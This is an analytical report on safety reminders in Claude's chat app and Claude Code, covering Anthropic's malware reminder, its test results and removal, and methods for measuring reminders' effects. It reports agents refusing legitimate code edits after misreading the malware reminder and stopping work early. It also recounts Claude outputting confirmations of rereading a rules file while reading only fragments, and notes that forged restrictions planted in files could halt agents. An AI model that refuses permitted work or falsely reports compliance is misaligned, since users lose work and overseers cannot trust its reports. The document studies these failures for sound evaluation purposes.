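An agent can complete its task but add unrequested remarks, such as an assurance that a file is harmless. It can also stop before the work is done, or reject a genuine reminder as an attack. Evidence on these problems is more limited than evidence on task success. Some of it is prompt text published by a company, which anyone can check. Some comes from a vendor or from many users describing the same behaviour, and some is one person's account. The longest record concerns a reminder in Anthropic's chat app, not in agents.

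### How a reminder reaches the output

Chat training teaches a model to respond to the newest message, and the model can mistake a reminder near the end of its context for a new message. Suppose the user asks the model to fix auth.ts and, below that request, the harness adds the rule against copying passwords. The model might begin its reply with "Understood, I won't copy any passwords," which would confuse the user, who never saw the rule.

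The model may also add remarks to the user to show that it has complied with a reminder. If it has been reminded to consider whether each file is malware, it might read auth.ts and write "This is an ordinary login module, not malware" before moving on to the tests.

An unexplained instruction can also look like prompt injection. If the password rule arrives inside the test results, the model might report it as suspicious and say it will ignore it. That is the right response to a real attack, but here the model would be ignoring a legitimate safety rule.

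Anthropic's chat prompts show how hard it is to tell genuine reminders from forged ones. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for that model in the chat app, Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message, because users can write such text and attribute it to Anthropic. But Anthropic adds its own long-conversation reminder to the same message. To help Claude tell them apart, the company promises never to send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions.

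A forged permission then fails the test and a real safety reminder passes. A forged restriction also passes. Few chat users would want to write one, but an attacker could plant one in a file to make an agent stop working.

The only account here of Claude rejecting a genuine reminder is weak evidence. In a post on the website Codependent AI, a user describes an October 2025 chat in which an inserted instruction told Claude to treat her as possibly malicious, and Claude mentioned the instruction, refused to follow it and carried on. Part of the post is in the voice of an AI persona, whose description of its own workings isn't evidence of how the model works. The post also attributes an episode in early September 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the date in that model's name is 29 September.

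### The long-conversation reminder

Anthropic gave its reason for this reminder in *System prompts*. It told Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both released in autumn 2025, that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", so it might add a set of reminders to the end of the user's message. Claude should follow them if they were relevant and otherwise continue normally.

The published prompts don't include the reminder's text. A copy that a user posted is about 530 words long, or roughly 740 tokens, about ten times the length of Claude Code's malware reminder. It has eight paragraphs. They tell Claude to:

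- avoid encouraging self-destructive behaviour
- never open a reply with praise
- use few emojis
- avoid describing actions between asterisks
- evaluate ideas critically
- watch for signs of mania or psychosis
- give honest feedback
- step out of a role-play if the user seems confused about what Claude is

The copy is probably genuine. It contains every passage Fitzgerald quotes in *The Long Conversation Problem*, and four of its paragraphs appear almost word for word in Anthropic's published prompt for Sonnet 4.5. Those four make up only about 200 of its 530 words. The rest, including the ban on opening with praise and the order to evaluate ideas critically, has no counterpart in that prompt. For Sonnet 4.5, the "reminder" was therefore mostly new instructions, which could change Claude's tone mid-conversation even if Claude had forgotten none of the original ones.

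Anthropic has not published the exact trigger for its reminders. Its *System Prompts* (2026) says they appear when a classifier flags the user's message or "some other condition" is met. Codependent AI describes the trigger as either a length threshold or a classifier's flag.

In 2025, Fitzgerald objected that the reminder text appeared in the reasoning that Claude displays, so users could read an instruction to watch them for mental illness. Fitzgerald quotes an unnamed user whose long chats had all recently turned into "a meta discussion" about the reminders, and concludes that this happens to every long conversation, but gives no count. The quotation also doesn't show who raised the subject. The user may have done so by objecting to a reminder they had read, even if Claude's replies never mentioned it.

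Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to hide such mechanisms from users. Users then couldn't react to the text, but Claude could still comment on it. Users would also find a sudden change of tone harder to explain. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, an essay from the same autumn, argues that inserted reminders damage trust and that Anthropic should instead end a chat if its suspicion is strong enough, though it concedes that people at the company know more. This advice is poorly suited to agents, because ending a session on a false alarm could waste hours of work.

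Anthropic kept the reminder after the complaints. It listed the reminder among six types of reminder and warning in April 2026, and the list still included it in November. Codependent AI reports that Anthropic softened the text after a petition in late 2025, but this is hearsay.

Anthropic did change the system prompt, which shared some of the reminder's wording. In 2025 the prompt included an instruction to stay alert for "escalating detachment from reality", even in conversations that began harmlessly. By April 2026 Anthropic had dropped that phrase and added that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, also includes an instruction to avoid claims about a user's mental state. These edits address users' complaints, though the prompts don't include Anthropic's reasons for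 making them.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents. According to Codependent AI, the reminder appears mainly in the chat app, and developers who use Anthropic's API don't receive it in the same form. Published prompts can't settle the question, because Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code, and even the chat prompts omit some sections, as Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Like many safety reminders in agents, the chat reminder was a fixed text that was irrelevant to most of the sessions that received it. But it was far longer than most agent reminders and concerned the user's state of mind, which a coding agent rarely has reason to discuss.

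### Remarks that a reminder may not explain

Fortune (2026) reported in May that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to go to sleep, often repeatedly. Claude told one user to do so "for the THIRD time tonight". It often had the time wrong. The number of reports makes the behaviour credible but doesn't support any particular cause.

Noqta (2026) lists the long-conversation reminder among several possible causes of the remarks. The 2025 copy of the reminder mentions eating and exercise but not sleep. Noqta also quotes an Anthropic employee who admitted that the model could be "too coddling at times" and hoped to fix this in future models. This suggests that the habit comes from training. If the remarks also appeared in long chats without the reminder, the reminder couldn't be the main cause.

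The same caution applies to remarks about malware in coding tools. Bolt, a service that builds web apps with AI models, reported in an incident notice that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally commented on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign", and sometimes paused or failed to complete the task. Bolt called this a formatting issue, advised users to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet, and later deployed a fix.

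One would expect such comments from a malware reminder, but Bolt doesn't mention one. The advice to switch suggests that the choice of model mattered. Bolt was able to fix the problem, which suggests that its own software could at least suppress it, perhaps by changing the prompt or filtering the output. The notice is better evidence than a single user's complaint because a company investigated and confirmed the behaviour, but it gives no rate and no example that another developer could reproduce.

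In *Regression*, the user of Anthropic's hosted agents who paid for abandoned sessions blames the malware analyses on a reminder attached to every file read.

### Telling the model to keep quiet

Anthropic has tried to prevent some of these remarks by instructing the model not to make them. In the text that Piebald extracted from Claude Code, the task-list reminder includes an instruction never to mention the reminder to the user. The note that a file has changed includes an instruction not to report the change, since the user already knows. These instructions suggest that Anthropic had seen or expected such remarks, but they don't show how often models made them or how well the instructions work. The section on reminders in Anthropic's chat prompts contains no such ban.

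An agent that is banned from mentioning a reminder may still reason about it, which uses tokens even if the user sees nothing. The ban can also hide the reason for a decision. If the agent leaves a password out of a configuration file because of a safety rule without saying so, the user may spend an hour looking for the fault. A better instruction would be to continue without comment when the rule doesn't apply, and to explain briefly when it changes the work.

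Early remarks matter even if they are harmless, because models tend to imitate their own earlier output. An agent that has written "not malware" after each of the first ten files may well write it after the eleventh, even if the harness has removed the reminder.

### Warnings about remaining tokens

A harness may show the model how much of its context is left so that it can save its progress in time. The model may instead respond to the warning by finishing early. These warnings can affect safety even though they are not safety reminders, because an agent that rushes to finish may skip a backup or a final check.

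*claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a user's comparison of two extracted chat prompts, shows a 190,000-token budget in one of them. The session in the earlier example, which starts with 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each request, would reach that budget after 90 requests. If a warning came at 80% of the budget, after 71 requests, an agent that wrapped up immediately would give up the remaining 19, about a fifth of its working time.

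An agent that stops early because of a token-count reminder would leave even more achievable work undone in a session with compaction, because the remaining context then doesn't limit the length of the job. A reminder that gives only the count omits this. A developer could add that the harness will compact the session automatically and that the agent should keep working.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition got better results by giving the model a limit of a million tokens while using no more than 200,000. Since the amount of text stayed within the old limit, the improvement suggests that the model's estimate of the remaining space caused the early stopping. This is one company's account of one model,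 which newer models have since replaced, and it included no figures.

Early stopping can have causes other than token warnings. One Claude user complained online that Opus tries to stop and "checkpoint" at the first opportunity during big jobs, even when the remaining work is fully specified. The user didn't mention a token warning. A developer could test whether a warning is responsible by running the same task with an accurate token count, a falsely high one and none.

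### Whether models learn to ignore repeated warnings

People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times without consequence, an effect called habituation. A model's weights don't change during a session, so it can't become habituated in quite the same way, but it could still pick up a pattern from its context. After fifty harmless files, the context contains fifty examples of a malware warning followed by ordinary work, and the model may treat the fifty-first file the same way, even if it is malicious. Unlike a person, the model would start afresh in a new session.

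*Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes behaviour that looks like habituation. The author used a hook, a small program that runs automatically, to remind Claude to reread a file of coding rules. After each reading, Claude had to output a fixed sentence confirming that it had done so. In one conversation, Claude kept confirming but used a setting that loads only part of a file, reading 30 lines, then 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10.

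The first 30 lines were about a fifth of the file, so the whole file had roughly 150. Seven complete readings would have covered about 1,050 lines, but Claude read 112, or 11%. The hook's only visible effect was the confirmation, an off-topic remark that the user had asked for and that did not show whether Claude had read the rules.

The author traces the first shortcut to a moment when the hook fired twice in a row. Claude read the whole file the first time and only part of it the second. Skipping text already in the context is sensible, and Claude may then have imitated its own partial readings. A commenter suggests instead that Claude gives little weight to unexplained orders in capital letters. Claude's own explanation, given when the author questioned it, isn't enough to choose between the two, because a model's account of its past behaviour may be wrong.

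It is also unclear whether the shortcuts did any damage. The author describes the coding rules through an analogy, a ban on peanuts in recipes, so readers can't check which rule Claude broke in the real project. The author has since forbidden partial readings, explained the hook's purpose and asked Claude to grade its own compliance. Because the author made all three changes at once, a clear improvement wouldn't show which one worked.

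This is a single anecdote about an order to reread a file. None of the experiments on reminders described earlier gave an agent dozens of identical warnings and then a step where the warning applied. Habituation in models is therefore plausible but unproven, and a developer shouldn't make safety reminders less frequent on that ground alone.

### A measure of off-topic output

Developers could track two simple figures instead of relying on anecdotes. The remark rate is the share of turns in which the agent visibly comments on a reminder whose rule doesn't apply. The token share is the proportion of all output tokens, including reasoning tokens, that are about the reminder.

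The remark rate and the token share can differ widely. Suppose an agent makes 80 requests and writes 500 tokens in each, for a total of 40,000. If eight responses contain a 20-token comment on malware, the remark rate is 10% but the token share is only 0.4%. If the agent instead uses 60 tokens of reasoning on the reminder in every response and never mentions it, the remark rate is zero and the token share is 12%. The user would notice the comments, but the hidden reasoning would only raise the bill.

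Both figures need a comparison with sessions without reminders, since an agent working on security software has good reason to write about malware. A keyword search is an easy first step but misses comments that don't use the keywords. A second model can label the turns, as long as a person checks a sample of its labels.

Rare remarks also take many turns to detect. If n independent turns contain no remark, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 clean turns, it could still be 1%, or an average of one stray remark per 100-turn session. Turns in the same session are not independent, because one remark makes another more likely, so the 300 turns should come from many sessions. Early stopping should be measured separately, as the share of runs that end with work unfinished although the agent could have continued.

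## The malware reminder in Claude Code, from deployment to removal

The malware reminder in Claude Code is the best-documented safety reminder in a working agent. Anthropic attached it to the result of every file read, published test results for successive models, and had removed it by the end of May 2026. While it was in place, users reported that agents misread it and refused ordinary work.

### A safeguard against hidden malware

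The reminder dealt with misuse that an agent can't recognise from the request alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives an example of what the company calls a covert request, in which a user asks for better error handling and logging in a file called App.jsx. The file name and the request are ordinary, but the file contains malicious code. The agent can discover this only by reading the file, so a reminder that arrives with the file's contents is well timed.

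Anthropic also tested overt requests, such as one for a script that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them, and dual-use requests. The dual-use requests involved files similar to those in the covert requests but had a defensive purpose, such as reporting on how a piece of malware behaves. The agent should refuse the overt and covert requests and carry out the dual-use ones.

Anthropic first ran the tests without safeguards. It then added the reminder together with an enhanced system prompt that explained how to recognise defensive work without improving malicious code.

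| Model | Safeguards | Overt requests refused | Covert requests refused | Dual-use requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Neither | 95.56% | 52.42% | 87.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both | 100% | 96.31% | 91.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neither | 80.00% | 77.00% | 54.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Both | 98.89% | 95.33% | 79.33% |

Sonnet 4.5 was already good at refusing openly malicious work. In a separate test without safeguards, it failed to refuse only 2 of 150 prohibited coding requests. It was weaker when malicious code came with an innocent request, and the two safeguards nearly eliminated that weakness.

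Both models completed more dual-use requests, so they had not simply become more cautious across the board. Covert and dual-use requests involve similar files, and a model that refused more often overall would have completed fewer dual-use requests. The increase suggests that both models became better at telling harmful work from defensive work.

However, the card doesn't include a result for the system prompt alone, so the test can't show how much of this improvement came from the reminder. With both safeguards, Sonnet 4.5's refusals of covert requests rose from 52.42% to 96.31%. The reminder could account for all of that gain or almost none of it. Anthropic kept both safeguards and also continued to monitor accounts for malicious coding.

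### Larger tests with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

For later models, Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts and 61 dual-use and benign prompts ten times each. It reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models in a November 2025 system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, used the same prompts, so the two cards' results are comparable.

| Model | Malicious requests refused, neither safeguard | Malicious requests refused, both safeguards | Legitimate requests completed, neither safeguard | Legitimate requests completed, both safeguards |
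|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.16% | 84.29% | 94.43% | 98.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |

The safeguards made less difference as models improved. They raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by 36 percentage points for Opus 4.1, 20 for Opus 4.5 and 16 for Opus 4.6. The gain for Opus 4.6 was still large, since it failed to refuse in about 82 of 490 runs without the safeguards and in about 2 with them. Anthropic decided to keep both safeguards for Opus 4.5 and again for Opus 4.6.

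These results gave no sign that the reminder caused over-refusal, since all five models completed more legitimate requests with the safeguards than without them. But Anthropic's examples of those requests are security work: running tools that map a network, testing websites for weaknesses and analysing penetration test results. Agents can do most of this work without editing ordinary source files, which users later saw them refuse to do.

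The malicious prompts may have been a poor match for the reminder as well. Anthropic's examples are writing malware, building tools for attacks that overload a website, and developing software that monitors people without their consent. These cards have no separate category for covert requests, where a reminder about the file has the clearest purpose. If the new set of prompts contained few such requests, testing with it could have missed much of the reminder's benefit.

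### Anthropic begins to withdraw the reminder

Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of the card, the reminder gave no additional benefit for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was now applying it only where it was effective. For Opus 4.6, this reversed a decision from two months earlier. *Claude Code*, another page of the summary, reproduces the results of testing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 without the reminder and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with it.

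If the reminder added nothing for Opus 4.6, the system prompt probably produced most of the 16-point gain in February. The February test changed both safeguards together, so it couldn't separate their effects. The reminder may have helped earlier models more, but Anthropic's published results for them don't separate its effect from the prompt's either.

Anthropic discussed the withdrawal again in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 later in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the company had begun removing the reminder from models where it had no measurable security benefit. Anthropic doesn't mention tokens, delays or refused edits, so the decision isn't evidence that it had measured those effects. It didn't need to measure them to justify the removal, since even a small drawback is too much for a safeguard with no measurable benefit.

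The withdrawal was gradual, and users still saw the reminder with Opus 4.7. They also found that its wording could be read as a ban on editing any code.

### What the reminder literally required

As users quoted it, the reminder told the model to consider whether each file it read was malware, and encouraged it to analyse any malware and explain its behaviour. It then stated that the model "MUST refuse" to improve or augment the code, with no condition such as "if the file is malware".

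The meaning depends on what "the code" refers to. Anthropic evidently meant the malware mentioned just before. The model could also take it to mean the file it had just read. The two readings amount to these rules:

- Intended: if a file is malware, refuse to improve it.
- Literal: whenever you read a file, refuse to improve it.

The rules lead to different behavior only when files are harmless. A model that followed the literal rule would score perfectly on a test of covert malicious requests, so such a test can't show which rule a model is following. Nearly all files in real coding sessions are harmless, so whether the agent can do its job depends on which rule it follows.

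The intended reading makes more sense in context, because checking a file for malware would be pointless if the answer made no difference, and a coding agent that isn't allowed to change code is of little use. But a capitalized "MUST" in a malware warning could lead a model to treat refusal as the safer mistake.

*Regression*, an online discussion of the problem, describes abandoned sessions in which agents refused to write code even after finding no malware. They treated the order to refuse as separate from the malware check, which matches the literal reading of the reminder. Better malware detection would have solved the problem if the agents had mistaken harmless files for malware, but it wouldn't help here.

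A model that follows instructions more exactly may be more likely to make this mistake. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company's announcement that the model "pays precise attention to instructions". The same sentence could have been harmful with Opus 4.7 but harmless with an earlier model that filled in the missing condition. This explanation is plausible but untested. One commenter in *Regression* was staying on both Opus 4.6 and an older version of Claude Code, so that choice can't show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

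### Five subagents on one job

The clearest report of the problem is issue 49363 in Claude Code's public GitHub bug tracker, from April 2026. A user ran five subagents in parallel on one pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project. Three refused to make legitimate edits, and the other two finished their work. All five had the same model, harness and prompt, but each had to read different files first.

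Five runs are enough to show that something was wrong. If subagents normally refused 1% of legitimate edits, independently of one another, three or more refusals would occur in about one in 100,000 jobs of five runs. A given user is unlikely to see that by chance, although Claude Code has a great many users, and those who see nothing unusual don't file bug reports.

The runs can't show how common the problem was. Even if they were a random sample, three refusals out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't random, since the subagents worked on the same project and the user reported them because they failed.

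The runs also don't establish the cause on their own. Every subagent that read a file should have received the reminder, including the two that finished, so its presence doesn't explain why some refused and others didn't. The files may have made the difference, since a malware warning might seem more relevant to code that handles passwords or network connections than to code that draws a button. The difference could also be due to chance, because the same model can respond differently to identical input. The user would have had to run each subagent several times on the same files, with and without the reminder, to tell these explanations apart.

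### Why subagents may refuse more often

The title of the issue refers specifically to subagents, and there are several reasons why they might be more vulnerable than the main session.

The main session's context may include the user's description of the project, discussion of a bug and approval of earlier changes, which suggest that the work is legitimate. A subagent normally has none of this context. One commenter in *Regression* told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and reports that Claude agreed and stopped scanning those files. A subagent wouldn't get this message unless the parent agent repeated it in the assignment.

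The main session may also contain many examples of the model interpreting the reminder as intended. If the model has read twenty files and edited ten of them, its context shows ten cases in which the reminder didn't prevent an edit. Models tend to repeat their earlier behavior, so the model is likely to make the eleventh edit too. A new subagent has no such examples in its context, and if it refuses its first edit, it will tend to keep refusing.

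The reminder also takes up a larger share of a subagent's context. An 87-token reminder is about 1.7% of a 5,000-token context but less than 0.1% of a 100,000-token one. These percentages are for one copy, and the main session may have accumulated many, so the difference in total share can be much smaller.

A refusal is harder to correct in a subagent than in the main session, where the user can reply that the file is safe and ask again. A subagent returns its refusal as its final answer, and the parent has to start another subagent, do the work itself or report a failure. Even if the main agent and subagents misread the reminder equally often, users would notice more failed jobs with subagents.

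These explanations are all hypotheses. The user who reported the five runs didn't compare them with five main sessions doing the same edits.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to state the missing condition. A reminder could instruct the model to refuse to improve a file only if it is malware, and otherwise to continue without comment. This would remove the literal ban on editing without adding tokens. The model would still have to consider each file, and could still misjudge a harmless one.

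A commenter in *Regression* suggested that the harness let the model check the file and then, if the file is harmless, rewind the session to the point before the check. This would go further than a temporary reminder by removing both the reminder and the reasoning about malware from the working agent's context. But the model would still have to reason about malware for every file, and wrongly judging a harmless file to be malware would still stop legitimate work.

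Others proposed workarounds that users could apply themselves, such as replacing the reminder in Claude Code's program file with empty text or sending requests through a program that filters it out. Both remove the safeguard even for malicious files, and neither works for customers of Anthropic's hosted agents, who can't change the harness. Telling the model that the code is safe is easier, but someone who wants help with malware can say the same thing.

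Anthropic had apparently fixed a related fault before. The issue's title describes a regression, a fault that has returned after a fix. The user who posted the issue for discussion claimed that Anthropic had acted the first time only because of an earlier discussion on the same site. The regression suggests that Anthropic's tests for new versions didn't include the ordinary edits that had failed before.

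### Complete removal and later results

Anthropic said in the Opus 4.8 card, dated May 28, 2026, that the reminder no longer gave a measurable security benefit for any model in Claude Code. The company had removed it entirely, leaving only the system prompt. The test now had 61 malicious prompts and 61 dual-use and benign ones, each run ten times, for 1,220 runs per model.

The table compares the results from May with those from April. A dash means the card or summary lists no result for that model.

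| Model | Reminder in April | Malicious requests refused, April | Malicious requests refused, May | Legitimate requests completed, April | Legitimate requests completed, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 96.72% | 95.41% | 92.75% | 91.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 83.31% | – | 93.84% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 80.94% | 89.34% | 97.47% | 92.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 91.15% | – | 91.83% |
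| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 95.08% | – | 92.12% |

Models in Claude Code therefore still refused most malicious requests after the reminder was removed. They also still failed about 8% of legitimate requests, so the reminder can't have been the only cause of such failures.

A new model doesn't necessarily need less prompting than the one before it. In the same card, Anthropic reports testing agents that operate a computer's graphical interface and command line, without safeguards. Opus 4.8 refused 81.70% of harmful tasks, compared with 89.29% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the decline largely to the newer model's greater willingness to start a task without examining whether it might be harmful. The malware reminder was meant to prompt such an examination. The test doesn't show that a reminder would have helped, but a developer who removes one should repeat the comparison with every new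 model.

Later system cards show no sign of a sharp drop in refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its safety tests for coding and computer use. Anthropic also continued to test for malicious use of coding agents with Claude Opus 5. These models were trained differently from their predecessors, and Anthropic later cut most of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of removing the reminder.

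The announcement covers Claude Code but doesn't mention the hosted agents that the user in *Regression* was paying for. To find out whether those agents still receive the reminder, a customer would have to check the raw requests, if the service shows them, or watch for the same refusals.

### Why rates from different cards are not comparable

The published refusal rates for Opus 4.6 do not isolate the effect of removing the reminder, because Anthropic changed the prompts between the two measurements. The model refused 99.59% of malicious requests with both safeguards in February and 83.31% without the reminder in April, a difference of 16 points. The outside summary notes that earlier models failed on new tasks involving ransomware.

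The new prompts could explain the whole decline, without any effect from the reminder. If the April test consisted of the 49 old prompts and 12 new ones, and Opus 4.6 still refused the old ones 99.59% of the time, it would score 83.31% overall if it refused the new ones in about 17% of runs.

The changes in Sonnet 4.6's scores after the removal don't show the reminder's effect. The model refused 80.94% of malicious requests with the reminder in April and 89.34% without it in May, while its success on legitimate requests fell from 97.47% to 92.88%. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the reminder had made the model less safe but more helpful. However, Anthropic warns that older models' scores changed because it had updated the evaluation. Mythos Preview had no reminder in either month, and its scores still fell by 1.3 and 1.6 points. Subtracting these changes from Sonnet 4.6's wouldn't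 isolate the reminder's effect, because an update can affect one model more than another.

Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 completed 87.00% of dual-use requests in its own card and, two months later, 96.56% of a new set of dual-use and benign requests in the Opus 4.5 card. The model was the same, so the change in requests could account for the difference of almost ten points. That difference is more than twice the 4.64-point gain from the two safeguards on the original dual-use test.

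Measuring the reminder's effect requires comparing results with and without it on the same test, with the same model, prompts and grading. Anthropic's statements that the reminder had no measurable benefit are presumably based on such comparisons. They are better evidence than any calculation that combines results from different cards, but without the underlying figures, outsiders can't tell how large a benefit the tests could have missed.

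### What short tests leave out

Each test scores an agent on one request, while a reminder on every file read recurs throughout a session. A fault too rare to notice in one request can become common over many. Suppose that the literal reading causes a refusal on 0.1% of file reads, independently each time. In 610 tests with one file read each, there is a 54% chance of seeing no such refusal. In a session with 100 file reads, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one.

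The scores also don't measure how much work the agent does before it succeeds. An agent that completes a request after a long analysis of harmless files gets the same score as one that completes it directly. One commenter in *Regression* argued that a check thorough enough to be meaningful would at least double the processing and fill the context with irrelevant reasoning about malware. Both that claim and another user's estimate of 400 tokens per read are guesses, and the refusal and success rates in the cards can't confirm or refute them.

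Another commenter described the reminder as insurance that protected Anthropic at its users' expense. This is partly fair, because customers who pay by the token bear the direct cost while Anthropic reduces its own risk. But potential victims of malware also benefit, and other commenters pointed out that Anthropic loses money on wasted tokens when customers pay a flat subscription or when computing capacity is short. A decision based only on counts of refusals and completed requests leaves out this cost, whoever pays it.

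Short tests can also underestimate the reminder's benefit, because the system prompt is still recent and the reminder adds little to it. The reminder might help more if the agent opened its first malicious file after three hours and several compactions. It might also help less, if the model had learned from a hundred harmless files to ignore the warning.

Anthropic's results therefore support removing this reminder for the kinds of request the company tested. They don't rule out that a better-worded reminder, shown only when a file looks suspicious, could help late in a long session.

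## How to test a reminder and choose its frequency and placement

Short tests can't show what a reminder does over hours of work, so a developer has to give agents the same long tasks under different reminder schedules and compare the results. The closest published work is a small pilot in *Holographic Invariant Storage* (Scrivens, 2026). It reinserted a safety instruction into the contexts of four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, in 720 trials. At 2 billion parameters, the model followed the instruction more closely with reinsertion than without it, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.013 before correction, 0.065 after). At 7 billion parameters, behaviour was already so safe that a reminder had no room to improve it. A new experiment therefore needs tasks in which the model sometimes breaks the rule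 without a reminder.

### Five versions of the same session

The experiment needs at least five versions of each session. The table describes them for the rule against copying passwords out of the code.

| Version | What the model receives | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | No statement of the rule | Default behaviour |
| Start only | The rule in the system prompt | Against no reminder: the effect of stating the rule once |
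| Periodic | The rule in the system prompt and a short reminder every n turns | Against start only: the total effect of repetition |
| Event | The rule in the system prompt and a reminder when the agent is about to write a configuration file | Against periodic: the effect of timing |
| Neutral | The rule in the system prompt and unrelated text of the reminder's length every n turns | Against periodic: the effect of the reminder's content |

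Without the neutral version, a developer can't tell whether a change comes from the rule or from the interruption. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) used a similar control. It tested agents whose harness told them to keep working whenever they stopped, which increased rule violations. Each message included a line saying that it did not come from the user. When the harness sent only that line, violations did not differ significantly from runs without messages in 23 of 24 comparisons, and one significant result in 24 is about what chance would produce. The increase therefore seems to have come from the instruction to continue rather than the interruption. Half of the added violations came before any message had arrived, when the agent had only its opening instructions to finish the work. A developer who ignored those opening instructions would have attributed all the added violations to the repeated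 messages.

When matching the length of a control text, a developer should count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, and should run every control on every model. In Gamage's study of prohibitions, one arm's context contained 20 descriptions of cloud tools and a control arm's contained 20 neutral descriptions. The tool descriptions averaged 482 tokens and the neutral ones 620, so the control context was about 2,800 tokens longer. Gamage ran this control on only two models, neither of which was among the four whose compliance the study tracked rule by rule.

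The event version will usually contain far fewer reminders than the periodic one, so a difference in their results could come from the number of reminders rather than their timing. A sixth version, with as many reminders as the event version but placed at random points, would separate the two effects.

### Tasks and measurements

The tasks should include three kinds of session. The first measures violations, because the quickest way to finish breaks the rule by copying the current password from auth.ts into a configuration file. The second is the best test of over-refusal, because the agent has to copy a placeholder password into the documentation, which only looks like a violation. The third involves no passwords, like most real work, and shows how much the reminder hurts performance when it is irrelevant.

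A test should place the decisive step after different amounts of text, for example 10,000, 100,000 and 400,000 tokens, and both before and after compaction. Shen and colleagues used a simple version of this design. After a long history, GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely when the user restated the rule and 76.3% when the user didn't. In all seven models tested, omitting the restatement reduced safe completion more after a long history than after a short one.

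For each run, the developer should record whether the agent finished the task, whether it broke the rule or refused legitimate work, how much it wrote about the reminder, and what the provider charged. A program can detect many violations, for example by searching the configuration file for the password. The developer should also log when each reminder appeared, because a reminder that never appeared produces the same scores as one that had no effect. Pydantic's toolkit emits an event for this purpose.

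Repeating long sessions from the beginning takes a lot of compute. To test the event-triggered reminder, the developer can save a session just before the decisive step and continue it many times from there, with and without the reminder. Sessions with periodic reminders have to run in full, because the earlier reminders may have changed what the agent did.

### How many runs the experiment needs

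Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and a reminder lowers this to 57%. Such a loss matters, and it is easy to miss. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code caused a drop of about this size on one evaluation after passing several weeks of tests. The number of independent runs needed in each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% and 57%, n is about 4,200. Five versions need 21,000 runs, which would cost about $64,000 at the $3.07 of the earlier example session, for one model and one session length.

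Detecting larger effects takes far fewer runs. About 380 runs per version are enough to detect a fall in task success from 60% to 50%, and about 70 are enough to detect a fall in violations from 12.4% to 1.0%, the change Shen and colleagues measured in GPT-5.5. A small experiment can therefore show that a reminder improves safety but miss a serious loss of task success. With 500 runs per version, the margin of error on the difference in success is about 6 points, so a loss of that size could still be reported as "no significant difference". The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval rules it out.

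These figures assume independent runs, but runs of the same prompt tend to agree. If k prompts each run m times and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, the standard error of the average is

√( p(1 − p)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ).

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of 61 legitimate prompts, and the model completed about 92% of them. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points if all runs are independent and 3.5 points if runs of the same prompt always agree. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the 610 runs are equivalent to 111 independent runs. Adding new prompts would reduce the standard error more than repeating the same ones.

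Repeating a test is least informative when nothing varies between runs. Gamage ran each test 30 times at temperature zero, where the model picks its most likely next token. In the condition without added tool descriptions, the conversation script and the tools' responses were also fixed, so 30 runs may provide little more information than one.

Running the same tasks in every version reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If a task's results in two versions have a correlation of 0.6, a developer can detect the 3-point loss with about 1,700 tasks, each run once per version. Finding out whether a reminder hurts one model 3 points more than another takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting the average effect.

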